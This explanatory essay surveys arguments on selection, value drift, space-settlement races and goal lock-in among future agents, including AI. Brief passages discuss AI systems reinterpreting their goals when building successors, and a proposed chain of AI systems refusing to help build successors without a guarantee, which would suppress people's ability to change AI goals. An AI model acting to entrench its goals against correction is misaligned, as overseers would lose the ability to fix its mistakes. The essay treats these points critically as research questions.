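Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to a contest between humans and AI systems whose aims nobody intended. He supposed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much "flexible influence". This means influence that its holder can later use for any purpose, such as money but not a half-built telescope. In Carlsmith's more general version, agents with good values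 can copy any rival's competitive strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage.

Jessica Taylor proved a precise version of this argument in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, the players divide a fixed total, and the rules treat all players alike. If 75 of 100 players form one coalition and the other 25 form another, the large coalition can split into three groups of 25 that each copy the small coalition's strategy. All four groups then play the same way under the same rules, so each can expect a quarter of the total, and the large coalition can expect three-quarters.

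A minority has no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, players choose from a long list of actions, and only those who choose the most popular one get anything. The majority can pick an action at random and all choose it, which leaves everyone else to guess. So even if good values are no disadvantage, they may keep their share only if the agents who hold them start out as a majority.

Taylor also notes that copying a rival can be hard, because what an agent should do to gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as where it is. If a rival gets rich by damming a river, someone in a desert can't do the same. She would have to work out the general method behind the dam and apply it to her own surroundings. The proof also assumes a fixed total, which excludes a long-used strategy in real conflicts, threatening to destroy what both sides want.

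In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai raised a different problem, which is that most people care much more about the near term and so would put only part of their resources into the contest for the far future. Christiano had suggested that this might give machines with long-range aims a one-time advantage, without changing how the contest then proceeds. But that advantage can be very large. If humans and machines have equal resources, and humans put a tenth of theirs into the long run while machines put in all of theirs, humans start with about 9% of the resources in the contest and keep that share. Wei Dai argued that this could lose much of the future's potential value, especially if people would have cared more about the long run after further thought. Christiano replied that he too worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future.

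### Races everyone would stop, and handicaps no treaty removes

Carlsmith's 2025 talk distinguishes two ways competition can harm good values. Countries in an arms race are like fish farmers who pollute a shared lake. Both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both have a reason to seek an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

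When the content of good values puts them at a disadvantage, an agreement is much harder to reach, because the rival is winning and may not want anything to change. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish these cases clearly enough. Carlsmith's main example of such a disadvantage is competing with locusts, a value system whose only aim is to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. He also lists several less exotic disadvantages.

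**Moral constraints.** A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or enslave, while its rival will do any of these when doing so gives it an advantage. They don't always give one, as Millidge's argument about repeated dealings shows, and liberal societies have competed well for the last century or two. But Carlsmith thinks that is a short record for judging every possible political system. If the most competitive system turned out to involve tyranny or great suffering, a good agent could copy it only by doing what it most wanted to prevent. Even a small disadvantage would matter over thousands of years.

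Agents who care about biological humans have to provide them with air, food and mild temperatures. A civilisation with the resources of a whole star might do this easily. The greater danger is that an enemy could threaten the humans, a tactic that wouldn't work against an agent with nobody to protect.

To prevent value drift, an agent that wants its successors to share its aims has to check them and correct the ones that stray. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip this work. It might well leave more descendants, but their aims could be anything, so the rival's own aims would neither control nor explain what they did.

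**Unequal persuasiveness.** Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. Crawford argues that fanatical movements do well when people are afraid and want to belong, because such movements offer a simple story with strong emotional appeal. He thinks the idea of doing the most good for everyone, across space and time, appeals mainly when life is peaceful and prosperous. But people who hold this idea may be better at compromise, which would bring them allies that fanatics can't keep.

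**Less reflection.** An agent that never asks whether its plan is a mistake can act sooner. Crawford thinks people who care about the whole future will hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know how much is at stake, how hard the consequences are to predict, and that they may be wrong about what is good. Someone who wants power next year has fewer reasons to wait. Acting hastily may ruin those who do it too, but if it succeeds even once and the result can't be reversed, the more careful agents lose.

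Several of these handicaps could also affect bad values. A cruel regime might have rigid taboos or a frail dictator to protect. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith agreed that his task was easier because he could choose which rivals good values would lose to. Some possible value system almost certainly has some advantage over ours, but his list doesn't establish whether a rival with a lasting advantage is likely to arise, which is the question that matters.

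### Descendants who know that they want descendants

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that what they value is having more descendants. Evolved creatures already behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. In humans, this behaviour comes from a jumble of habits and desires that we understand poorly. Hanson calls his prediction one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

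Hanson reasons that habits fail when circumstances change. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but it is less helpful where sweets are easy to buy. A creature that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do in either setting. He expects that in a varied and changing world, such creatures will outcompete those that still rely on a jumble of tastes.

He thinks the prediction holds whether our descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any form of government. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a world democracy or an autocrat decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over the democracy or win the autocrat's approval. In each case, those who succeed would seek approval or influence as a means to having descendants. The prediction would not change much if whole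 communities reproduced as units, since selection would then favour communities that value their own reproduction.

Spreading one part of a way of life is not enough to dominate the long-run future. If someone devotes her life to making the colour purple popular, there may be more purple for a while. But if her devotion leaves her with fewer children, students and imitators than her rivals have, there will eventually be fewer people who promote purple, and the colour will decline too. Hanson applies the same reasoning to people who build bridges or make inventions for everyone's benefit at the expense of passing on whatever made them public-spirited. Their work gives civilisation more bridges now, but there will be fewer people to build them later.

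This seems to contradict Christiano, who expects selection not to favor any long-range aim over another. The two can agree while the contest lasts, because someone who wants telescopes and reinvests everything behaves just like someone who wants descendants. Their behavior differs once the telescope lover starts building telescopes, since the other never stops making descendants. So Christiano's conclusion fits a contest that ends and leaves the owners secure, while Hanson's fits one that never ends. Carlsmith adds a reason to expect a shift toward Hanson's outcome even before anyone starts spending, which is that agents who come to value power or growth for its own sake may have an edge over those who value it only as a means.

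The descendants Hanson describes would dominate under both definitions. Suppose one lineage of them fills the galaxy. It dominates by number, since nearly everyone belongs to it. It also dominates by control, because its members pictured a galaxy full of their descendants and worked to bring it about. If they had wanted telescopes from the start, there would have been more telescopes and fewer descendants. They never chose their aim, but the test for control allows inherited aims.

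With many rival lineages, each would control roughly its own share. If one turned from reproducing to building telescopes, the others would take its place, and the galaxy would still be full of creatures that wanted descendants. No lineage would control that outcome, and neither would we if our own aims had disappeared along the way.

### Whether selection lasts long enough

The prediction depends on what Hanson calls "sufficient" selection, which may take a very long time. The more closely Christiano's argument holds, the smaller the difference in fitness between a patient telescope lover and someone who wants only descendants. If telescope lovers spend just a millionth of their wealth on telescopes each year, their wealth will grow 0.0001 percentage points more slowly. Starting with half of all wealth, they would still have 1% after about 4.6 million years.

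A lasting world government could well form in that time and interrupt selection. Value drift could also cancel such a small advantage, as copying errors can, if more than about one in a million of those who want only descendants changed their aims each year. Hanson's prediction therefore requires very faithful copying and a very long contest, unless agents with other aims spend much more freely than this.

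Many agents would probably spend some of their resources on things other than growth. People today spend most of their income on things other than descendants, and if this made their wealth grow one percentage point a year more slowly than their competitors', their share of all wealth would fall from half to 1% in about 460 years. Selection could remove careless spenders quickly but take millions of years to remove patient ones, so there might first be a long period when far-sighted agents with many different aims held most of the resources.

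A stable world would also weaken Hanson's reason for expecting abstract aims. If the environment stopped changing, old habits would keep working, and a creature with the right tastes might do as well as one that understood what the tastes were for. Hanson adds that there may be conditions under which the best way to have descendants also serves some other set of values, but he doubts anyone could maintain those conditions for long. The only real escape he sees is for a civilisation-wide government to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks the drawbacks of that would be too great.

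## Competition to settle space

Patient agents can hold on to any long-range aim if the contest between them eventually ends. That contest may last longest in space, because there is so much to claim. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models a race to settle space. He wrote the paper partly for astronomers looking for alien civilizations, who mostly relied on hunches about how advanced societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, argued that aggressive societies would destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones would live long enough to settle a galaxy. Hanson wanted to predict settlers' behavior without guessing at their characters. He reasoned that if a wave of settlement goes on for long enough, the settlers at its front will be those who travel fastest, whatever their other traits.

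### Seeds, oases and the fastest sustainable speed

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed, a craft that can start a colony, lands at an oasis and builds an economy. The colony later launches its own seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because claims to unoccupied stars are hard to enforce against rivals who fly at a large fraction of the speed of light.

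The number of surviving seeds that a colony delivers to the next oases is

G = R / (C × A)

- R is what the colony has to spend on seeds when it launches them. It grows with the time spent at the oasis.
- C is the cost of one more seed, which depends on the seed's speed and on how well it withstands collisions.
- A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip, on average. It rises with distance.

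If each generation of colonists travels x light-years and takes T years from one landing to the next, including the time spent at the oasis, their average speed is x/T. Hanson shows that the colonists at the very front are those who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more, a condition that does not depend on what they want.

Suppose each colony at the front delivers ten surviving seeds. A colony that launches a little earlier, or aims a little farther, will have fewer surviving seeds, but they will land ahead of everyone else's. After enough generations, the front consists of that colony's descendants, and even faster colonies can then displace them in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1, because any further gain in speed would make the line die out. A colony at the front might then launch a trillion seeds and leave just one successor.

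In a made-up example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten fail in every 10 light-years. A colony can choose how long to build before it launches:

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years in flight | Average speed (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 light-years | 20 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 50 light-years | 100 | 0.25 |

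Of these three groups, the colonists who stay 40 years end up at the front. They leave just as growth at the oasis begins to slow, which matches a general result of the model for a constant risk per light-year.

Suppose some colonists prefer large families. They also build for 40 years and launch 1,000 seeds, but they aim only 20 light-years away, so ten seeds survive. Their average speed is 0.25 times the speed of light, and after 10,000 years they are 500 light-years behind the front. They leave ten times as many successors in the first generation, but more and more of their seeds arrive at oases that others already own. Gardeners and telescope builders who stop to enjoy an oasis also fall behind.

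Selection at the frontier also favors sturdy seeds very strongly. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises a seed's chance of surviving to one in a million. Frontier colonists should therefore value a million sturdier seeds as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

The colonists would also be patient, as we would expect from Christiano's argument, but only about some investments. Once the wave has settled into a steady shape, they would not discount returns that keep up with it, however long those take, but they would discount returns that fall behind. For example, they would value a concert in a billion years only if it helped somebody near the front.

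This requires enough variety in what colonists do, enough independence for each colony to follow its own strategy, and enough time for the fastest to pull ahead. It also requires technology to have stopped improving, which Hanson thinks plausible once people know the laws of physics well and have explored most possible designs.

### What the wave burns and what it leaves

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth to launch seeds, nearly all of which may fail. They ignore projects that take a long time to produce benefits. For example, collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. Some good oases even stay empty, because a seed searching for the last few would too often find oases that were already occupied.

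So the model predicts that settlers would waste resources but not exhaust them. Hanson therefore suggested that a wave of settlement might already have passed through our part of the universe. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that the matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. If mature civilizations use most of what they can reach, this is evidence that none has been here. It is weaker evidence on Hanson's model, because the wave would have left the starlight unused. He proposed looking for a distant wall of recent settlement, a local shortage of materials that support fast growth, and rubbish where those materials used to be.

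The fastest colonists win the front, but they may not dominate, because slower colonists could use the leftovers and end up with much of the matter. A second wave that travels at 79% of the speed of the first covers about half the volume in the same time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), and its colonists might have quite different preferences. Hanson says that neglecting slower waves is perhaps the paper's most serious omission.

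### The colonists who stay behind

Ten years later, Hanson applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of those descendants. Life at the frontier would have no luxuries and be as hard as it is for most wild animals, though he thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

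According to the 2008 paper, the race would start once enough varied groups are so far away and moving so fast that threats and rewards from home can do little to change how they behave. While the economy around the Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun any group that breaks away. It loses that power as growth slows.

Hanson adds that even a colony with the best possible strategy can fall behind after a few failed landings. Its descendants would then give up a middling speed for a chance at a much higher one, even at the risk of a much lower one. Some colonists might also cooperate in long "threads" that stretch back from the front, so that their seeds do not aim at the same star.

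If colonists did nothing but race, the space far behind them would hold mostly wrecks and abandoned colonies. The later paper's biggest change is that a lineage can occasionally leave a few members at an oasis, with instructions to stay there, and hardly slow down. Selection works only weakly against this. Those members build up the oasis and repopulate its deserted neighbours, so the region becomes lively and full. Hanson assumes that whoever develops an oasis first can hold it with little effort.

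Who fills the region then depends on how often each type stays. Suppose one type settles 90% of the oases at the front and leaves people behind at 1% of them, while another settles 10% and leaves people behind at half of those. The first type keeps 0.9% of all the oases and the second keeps 5%. The second would therefore start with about 85% of the oases that are still occupied, even though it was a small minority of the racers.

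Nearly all settled space ends up behind the front. If the race takes place in the outermost 1% of a sphere's radius, it occupies only about 3% of the volume. Hanson describes the habits of those who stay behind as "somewhat arbitrary", because selection for speed does little to determine them. Local competition might eventually favour some habits over others. Until it does, selection has barely affected the aims of colonists in most of the settled universe, even in a model built to show its power.

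### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Shulman described a civilization, the Eudaimonians, that would stay behind on purpose. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. Their neighbours, the Locusts, want only to expand as fast as possible. Both start at about the same time, and no one else is within reach.

The Eudaimonians can race as the Locusts do, and start creating happy lives only when there is little left to race for. Their probes need only carry an extra instruction to do so. Any probe in such a race would need software, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimates that the extra instruction might add a billionth to that. It need not describe a happy life, since it could simply tell the probe to obey orders sent later. Because engines, shields and factories could weigh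 far more than the data, he suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

The Eudaimonians lose ground equal to the speed penalty multiplied by the distance the Locusts have travelled. If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians have a 10-light-year lead towards everything directly on their own side. The Locusts erase that lead after travelling roughly 10 light-years divided by the penalty.

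| Speed penalty | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Where the Locusts erase a 10-light-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 10 trillion light-years |
| One in a million | 10,000 light-years | 10 million light-years |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | about 1,000 light-years |

With Shulman's penalty, light could cross the gap in under four days. A penalty of one in a million would create a gap of about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. If only speed mattered, even that gap would let the Locusts be first to reach nearly every galaxy more than 10 million light-years away.

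Who arrives first would depend on luck as well as speed, because stars lie at uneven distances and probes run into debris. If luck made arrival times vary by a million years either way, a lag of 10,000 years would barely change the odds, but a probe that lagged by 100 million years would still lose. Shulman's argument can therefore hold even if the penalty is far larger than he estimates, as long as luck matters enough, but it fails if caring about happiness slows a probe by anything close to 1%.

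### Why small penalties do not compound for ever

In an infinite universe that did not expand, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead, and they would have surrounded the Eudaimonians long before then. In our universe, the space between distant galaxies is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so light that leaves here today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts this limit at about 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, measured to where the galaxies are now. That is far short of the 10 trillion light-years the Locusts would need.

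The expansion of space also makes speed matter when there are no rivals. In the calculations Sandberg reports, a probe that leaves at half the speed of light and never refuels can reach only about 4 billion light-years, because it slows relative to the expanding space around it. If it stops every billion years to accelerate again, it can reach about 7.5 billion light-years.

Because the race to claim galaxies eventually ends, burning resources for speed stops making sense at some point. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn as freely as the Locusts if it won them more galaxies in the end. Later, extra speed would win them less because fewer galaxies would be unclaimed, and nobody who wants to use the last ones has a reason to burn them. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so the Eudaimonians would claim much of their territory late. Locusts stuck behind the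 front would keep burning resources for speed. Shulman imagines them taking whole solar systems apart for a one in ten trillion chance of catching up.

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work, because someone who controls much of the early frontier can control much of what remains unburned, provided they compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis only once it is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Programming it still requires the people who write the instructions to have the foresight before the first launch, and the probes to copy those instructions without error.

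Another reader asked why anyone would add happiness when a plain replicator is easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would require enormous resources, and that expansion for its own sake would do little to rally support. People would be more willing to fund probes that promised them defence, information or something else they valued. If so, agents with aims would at least choose what the first probes carried.

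### Fewer, longer jumps

Hanson's 2008 paper assumes that nobody will build a seed that can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one go. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued the opposite, describing how a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe's descendants could then settle the stars around them.

The length of a jump matters because longer jumps leave fewer generations for selection to act. Crossing 10 billion light-years in jumps of 30 light-years takes about 333 million generations. If probes stop only where large concentrations of galaxies provide fuel, which Sandberg suggests might be every 100 million parsecs, the crossing takes about 31 generations. If a wasteful type starts at 1% of the colonists and leaves 1% more successors per generation than the others, it would still make up less than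 1.4% of colonists after 31 generations, but nearly all of them after a few thousand.

Whether probes can make long jumps depends on what they hit on the way. In Sandberg's model, the number of probes that must be sent for one to arrive rises exponentially with distance. If a typical probe can fly a distance d before dust destroys it, a trip of 10d takes about 22,000 probes, and a trip of 30d takes about 10 trillion. So a journey tends to need either fairly few probes or too many to be feasible. If d is a few light-years, the future looks like the one Hanson describes, but if d is a few billion light-years, selection has hardly any time to act during the journey.

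Sandberg also calculates what speed costs. If a civilization makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses, the probes leave at

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Spending half the mass on energy gives 87% of light speed, spending 90% gives 99.5%, and spending 99% gives 99.995%. The last step leaves a tenth as many probes of the same size and makes them only half a percent faster. Over 10 billion light-years, though, they would arrive about 50 million years sooner, so a civilization with a close rival might well do it.

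Dust, radiation and heat limit how fast probes can fly, however many resources are used. Sandberg finds that reaching this limit takes very few resources compared with what the probes can claim, and concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste much. He makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the limit. Neither can win by flying faster, so they may launch huge numbers of extra probes to improve their chances.

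Until both sides are flying as fast as anyone can, the side with more resources has a bigger advantage than Christiano's argument would suggest. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster and reach them all first. A group with 51% of the resources could therefore take all the galaxies rather than 51% of them. Even if good values were no handicap, a group that held them could lose everything by starting out slightly poorer, unless it could surprise the other side.

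Flying straight to a distant target can also take longer than stopping to gather resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. The richer group could have done the same, so flying directly was a mistake.

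Sandberg still sees risks in settling space. Groups far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements, so they have to set rules before they lose contact. If they fight, or race to use up resources, the loss could be enormous. He cites an argument that resources may be up to 10³⁰ times as valuable if their owners save them for the very distant future.

### Locusts that gain by burning

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with their competitors because carrying an extra instruction takes almost no resources. In Carlsmith's harder case, agents are at a disadvantage if they want to keep the galaxies they reach. His locusts burn all of each galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or with paperclips, would be very reluctant to do this.

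Two competitors that both value unburned galaxies could agree to slow down. Suppose each holds half the galaxies and burns nine-tenths of its share to keep level with the other. Each ends up with 5% of the total, but could have 50% if both slowed down. A locust has no reason to make this deal, because an unburned galaxy is worth nothing to it and the only thing anyone could offer it is more to burn. Its competitor must therefore burn galaxies it wants to keep or fall behind.

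How much this matters depends on whether burning a galaxy lets locusts spread 1% faster. Carlsmith says the physics is uncertain and that he is no expert in it. A probe that already flies at 99.5% of the speed of light cannot go 1% faster, since light is only half a percent faster. Locusts could still gain by spending less time at each stop, but with thirty stops in 10 billion light-years there is not much time to save. If jumps are short or probes are slow, however, locusts could gain far more. They are thus most dangerous in a universe like Hanson's, with many short jumps, because burning each oasis could help at every step.

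One reply to the talk puts a number on the danger. It appears to be by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks it about 80% likely that whoever reaches a resource first can defend it cheaply, and estimates that letting locusts compete unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The arithmetic seems to be

expected loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

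This calculation assumes that locusts take nothing if defenders have the advantage and everything if attackers do. The first assumption looks too optimistic, because locusts could still reach some unclaimed galaxies first. If they took a tenth of everything that way, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. The second may be too pessimistic, since locusts might fail to take everything even when attackers have the advantage. The 80% chance that defenders have the advantage is a guess, and the reply supports taking precautions until it is known which side has it.

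Greenblatt considers two other dangers comparable. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. Someone with few resources might be able to use it to destroy everything unless there were policing everywhere. The other is a rush to launch the first probes, which would disadvantage people who want to think before they act.

A civilization that spends 10,000 years deciding what it values falls about 10,000 light-years behind a rival that sets out immediately at close to light speed. It would fall equally far behind over a 10-billion-light-year trip by flying one part in a million slower. If it learned during the delay to fly about one part in 100,000 faster, it could catch up on the way to a galaxy a billion light-years away, but not on the way to the nearest stars.

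## Whether agents could bring selection under control

An agent that hopes to shape the long run through successors needs them to keep its aims. A probe sent to a distant galaxy, for example, is useful to its builders only if its descendants, perhaps dozens of generations later, still want what the builders wanted. An agent could stop selection by removing variation, inheritance or unequal copying, but it needs inheritance to pass its values to its successors. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers the other two. Agents could keep unwanted types from arising, or change which types leave the most copies.

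### Exact copies

Technicians could compare a copied upload with the original several times before running it. Bostrom also imagines encrypting the instructions of tiny self-copying machines, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Parents of biological children could scan embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling their genes.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed set of goals for millions or even billions of years. In response to a reader's question, a calculation in the discussion of the paper works out how much extra storage this would take for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. It assumes that each bit has a chance p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any day, a rate reported for ordinary computer memory. The computer stores several copies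 of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. An error then survives only if most copies of the same bit flip on the same day.

| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that the majority flips | State of the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Over 99% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | 3p² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²² | About two million errors |
| 5 | 10p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³² | A one in ten thousand chance of any error |

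An earthquake could still destroy the whole machine, so the calculation includes backups at five sites. If each site has a one in a thousand chance of losing its data on a given day, and engineers restore it within a day, the chance that all five fail together at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. This requires 25 times the original storage and a civilization that can supply electricity and new hardware throughout.

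The same reader wondered whether a civilization that used 96% of its storage for spare copies would lose to one that did not. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, need this much protection. Random errors might also split a civilization into squabbling factions. If so, even rulers who don't care about value drift would spend resources on preventing errors, so those who do care would be at little disadvantage.

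However, exact copying protects every type equally. A line of telescope builders could keep wanting telescopes for a billion years, but a line of locusts could keep its drive to spread for just as long. With no copying errors to offset it, even a tiny difference in their growth rates would compound. Error correction would prevent accidental new types, but it would not stop selection among existing ones.

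### New types without copying errors

Bostrom doubts that even exact copying would prevent new types. An upload that combines parts of several minds may end up with a character that none of them had. People also change as they grow up, learn, hear new ideas or acquire new abilities, so a perfect copy of someone who loves music might come to care only about making more copies. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experiments, personal enhancement and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

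He adds that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Preventing new agents of this type would do no good while the existing ones multiplied, and he sees no ethical way to remove those already here. He would use prevention only in clear cases, for instance through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

Readers of *Intelligence or Evolution?* disagreed about whether superintelligent machines would escape these problems. One argued that the machines could suppress mutation using perhaps 0.001% of their resources, and would want to because they could improve themselves better by design than by mutation. Another objected that error correction doesn't keep goals stable when an agent's ability to reason changes. A machine might store the instruction "protect people" perfectly and still change its mind about who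 counts as a person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the same worry, that an AI may reinterpret its goals when it updates itself or builds its own successor.

The first reader replied that an agent would rarely take such a risk with its own goals, and would finish upgrading itself before it spread to other stars. Selection would then act on a handful of risky changes instead of millions. That seems plausible for agents that have little left to learn, but a civilization that is still making discoveries can't arrange to make them all before it leaves.

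Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an upload, before changing itself, gives someone it trusts the power to undo the change if the earlier self would have disapproved. That could be a copy of the upload made before the change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar chain of guarantees for AI systems, in which each system refuses to help build a successor unless it carries the same guarantee. But steering even one generation reliably is hard, and small failure rates compound. If each handover preserved the guarantee 99.9% of the time, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand handovers. Such a chain would also deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, and many consider that ability necessary for preventing accidents.

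Bad reasoning could do as much damage as a changed goal. In the discussion of *AGI and lock-in*, a reader imagined a civilization that has permanently committed itself to producing happiness. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design of mind would yield twice as much happiness from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share, and the new minds are good at something other than producing happiness. The stored goal is unchanged, but the civilization no longer gets what its founders aimed at.

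The reply suggested repeating important reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. A more extreme option, which the reply called a bad idea, is to limit most AIs to narrow jobs and let none do anything like ethics or philosophy. The reader answered that we learn little from showing that such stability is feasible if the only way to get it sacrifices 99% of the future's potential value.

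Fixed goals may also put agents at a competitive disadvantage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence stays adaptive in an unpredictable world by keeping many different values in balance. If that is right, agents that preserve one simple goal may lose to agents that let their values adjust. That advantage would presumably shrink if the world became predictable.

### Changing which types are fit

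Bostrom doesn't expect prevention to be enough, so he relies mainly on changing how many copies each type leaves. Laws and customs can change this because they are part of the environment that determines fitness. He rejects describing this as helping the weak, because how a society works partly determines who is strong in it.

A ban on outsourcing (renting separate modules to replace parts of one's mind) would give up all the work that modules do best. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that modules would do only the jobs where they are much more productive than those minds.

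The uploads who spend 1% of their income on music show how a subsidy could work. They leave 0.99 replacements each, while everyone else leaves one. Suppose a government taxes everyone else at 0.5% and divides the money among the music lovers. When the two groups are equal in size, each leaves about 0.995 replacements per member, so their shares of the population stay the same. The population shrinks slightly until incomes recover. If music lovers become rarer, each gets a larger payment and their share rises again, and the reverse happens if they become more common. The tax therefore holds them at about half the population. A tax of only 0.01% would hold them at about 1%.

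This is frequency-dependent selection created by law, and it works only if officials can tell who loves music. Hanson's prediction that selection under any government will favour those who win its approval applies here. An upload that plays a recording to an empty room may qualify for the subsidy at almost no cost, and its copies will multiply until the officials notice. Whoever sets the tax has to keep correcting it as the population evolves in response.

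Bostrom cares about how much eudaemonic agents have, rather than their share of the total, so he would not tax every other type of agent out of existence. Robots without feelings, for example, might own property and still make eudaemonic agents richer by increasing total production.

An economist might ask why eudaemonic agents need a subsidy, since people who like concerts already pay for them and governments don't usually tax investment just to encourage spending. Bostrom gives three reasons why a market might still fail to protect these agents.

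- **Theft.** Owners may be unable to keep what they have. Rich and productive rivals could seize it by force, or gradually persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect protection of existing property would leave unclaimed regions of space to whoever expands fastest.
- **Changing tastes.** Some eudaemonic agents may lose their eudaemonic preferences or have successors who don't share them. If one in a thousand did so in each generation and nobody changed the other way, half would be gone after about 700 generations.
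- **Free riding.** A million people might each gladly pay $10 to keep eudaemonic minds in existence. But one person's $10 makes no noticeable difference, so each spends it on something else, and the minds disappear although everyone wanted them to survive.

### Why selection returns one level up

A single country could adopt the music tax, but its economy might grow more slowly than that of a neighbour that devoted all its resources to growth. Selection would then act on countries instead of individual uploads. If two countries started equal and the tax reduced growth by half a percentage point a year, the country with the tax would have less than 1% of their combined wealth after a thousand years. A government that expected this might abolish the tax long before its country fell far behind.

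This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can adopt a policy that lowers production without being overtaken. It still has to stop rivals from arising inside it, and he expects it to tax different types of agent differently and perhaps ban the most dangerous ones. Otherwise it could leave its inhabitants largely alone and even let them experiment, since it could step in later if something went wrong.

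Bostrom mentions in passing that this argument does not apply if eudaemonic agents are also the most productive, because a country then loses nothing by favouring them. If Millidge is right that affection and trust help groups win, part of what people value would need no protection, and a singleton would matter only for protecting the rest.

Bostrom is also not certain that eudaemonic agents would lose a war. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents would probably not line up on opposite sides, and unlike plants or animals they could form alliances. Future agents might be able to inspect and change their own motives to commit themselves permanently to an ally. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning coalition before the war ended and remain safe, because their allies could not betray them. But a permanent coalition with no remaining enemies is a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would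 prefer to create one without a war.

In space, a singleton can't send police to every colony. Bostrom proposes sending only settlers who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws, one of which would require them to give the same desire to all their successors. The standards for checking successors would rise with technology, so that each colony's chance of defecting approached zero. That chance would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rises. If colonies doubled in each generation while the risk per colony only halved, the expected number of defectors would be the same in every generation, and one would almost certainly appear eventually. A singleton could also delay settling distant space until it had the technology to stay in control.

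### Assadi's three barriers

Assadi thinks a singleton is one of several ways to keep competition from determining the future. He counts a future as evolutionary only if competition makes it differ from the one that the previously dominant actors would have deliberately chosen. The difference must be lasting and significant, but the result need not be bad.

Competition could produce an evolutionary future by keeping an unwanted practice dominant indefinitely, as might happen once technology stops changing. It could also do so by changing what people value, so that even if they later gained control, they would choose something their ancestors would not have. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied is not an evolutionary future, because the parties would have accepted it in a bargain. Competition is also not a sign of one when somebody set it up for a purpose, as voters do with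 elections.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

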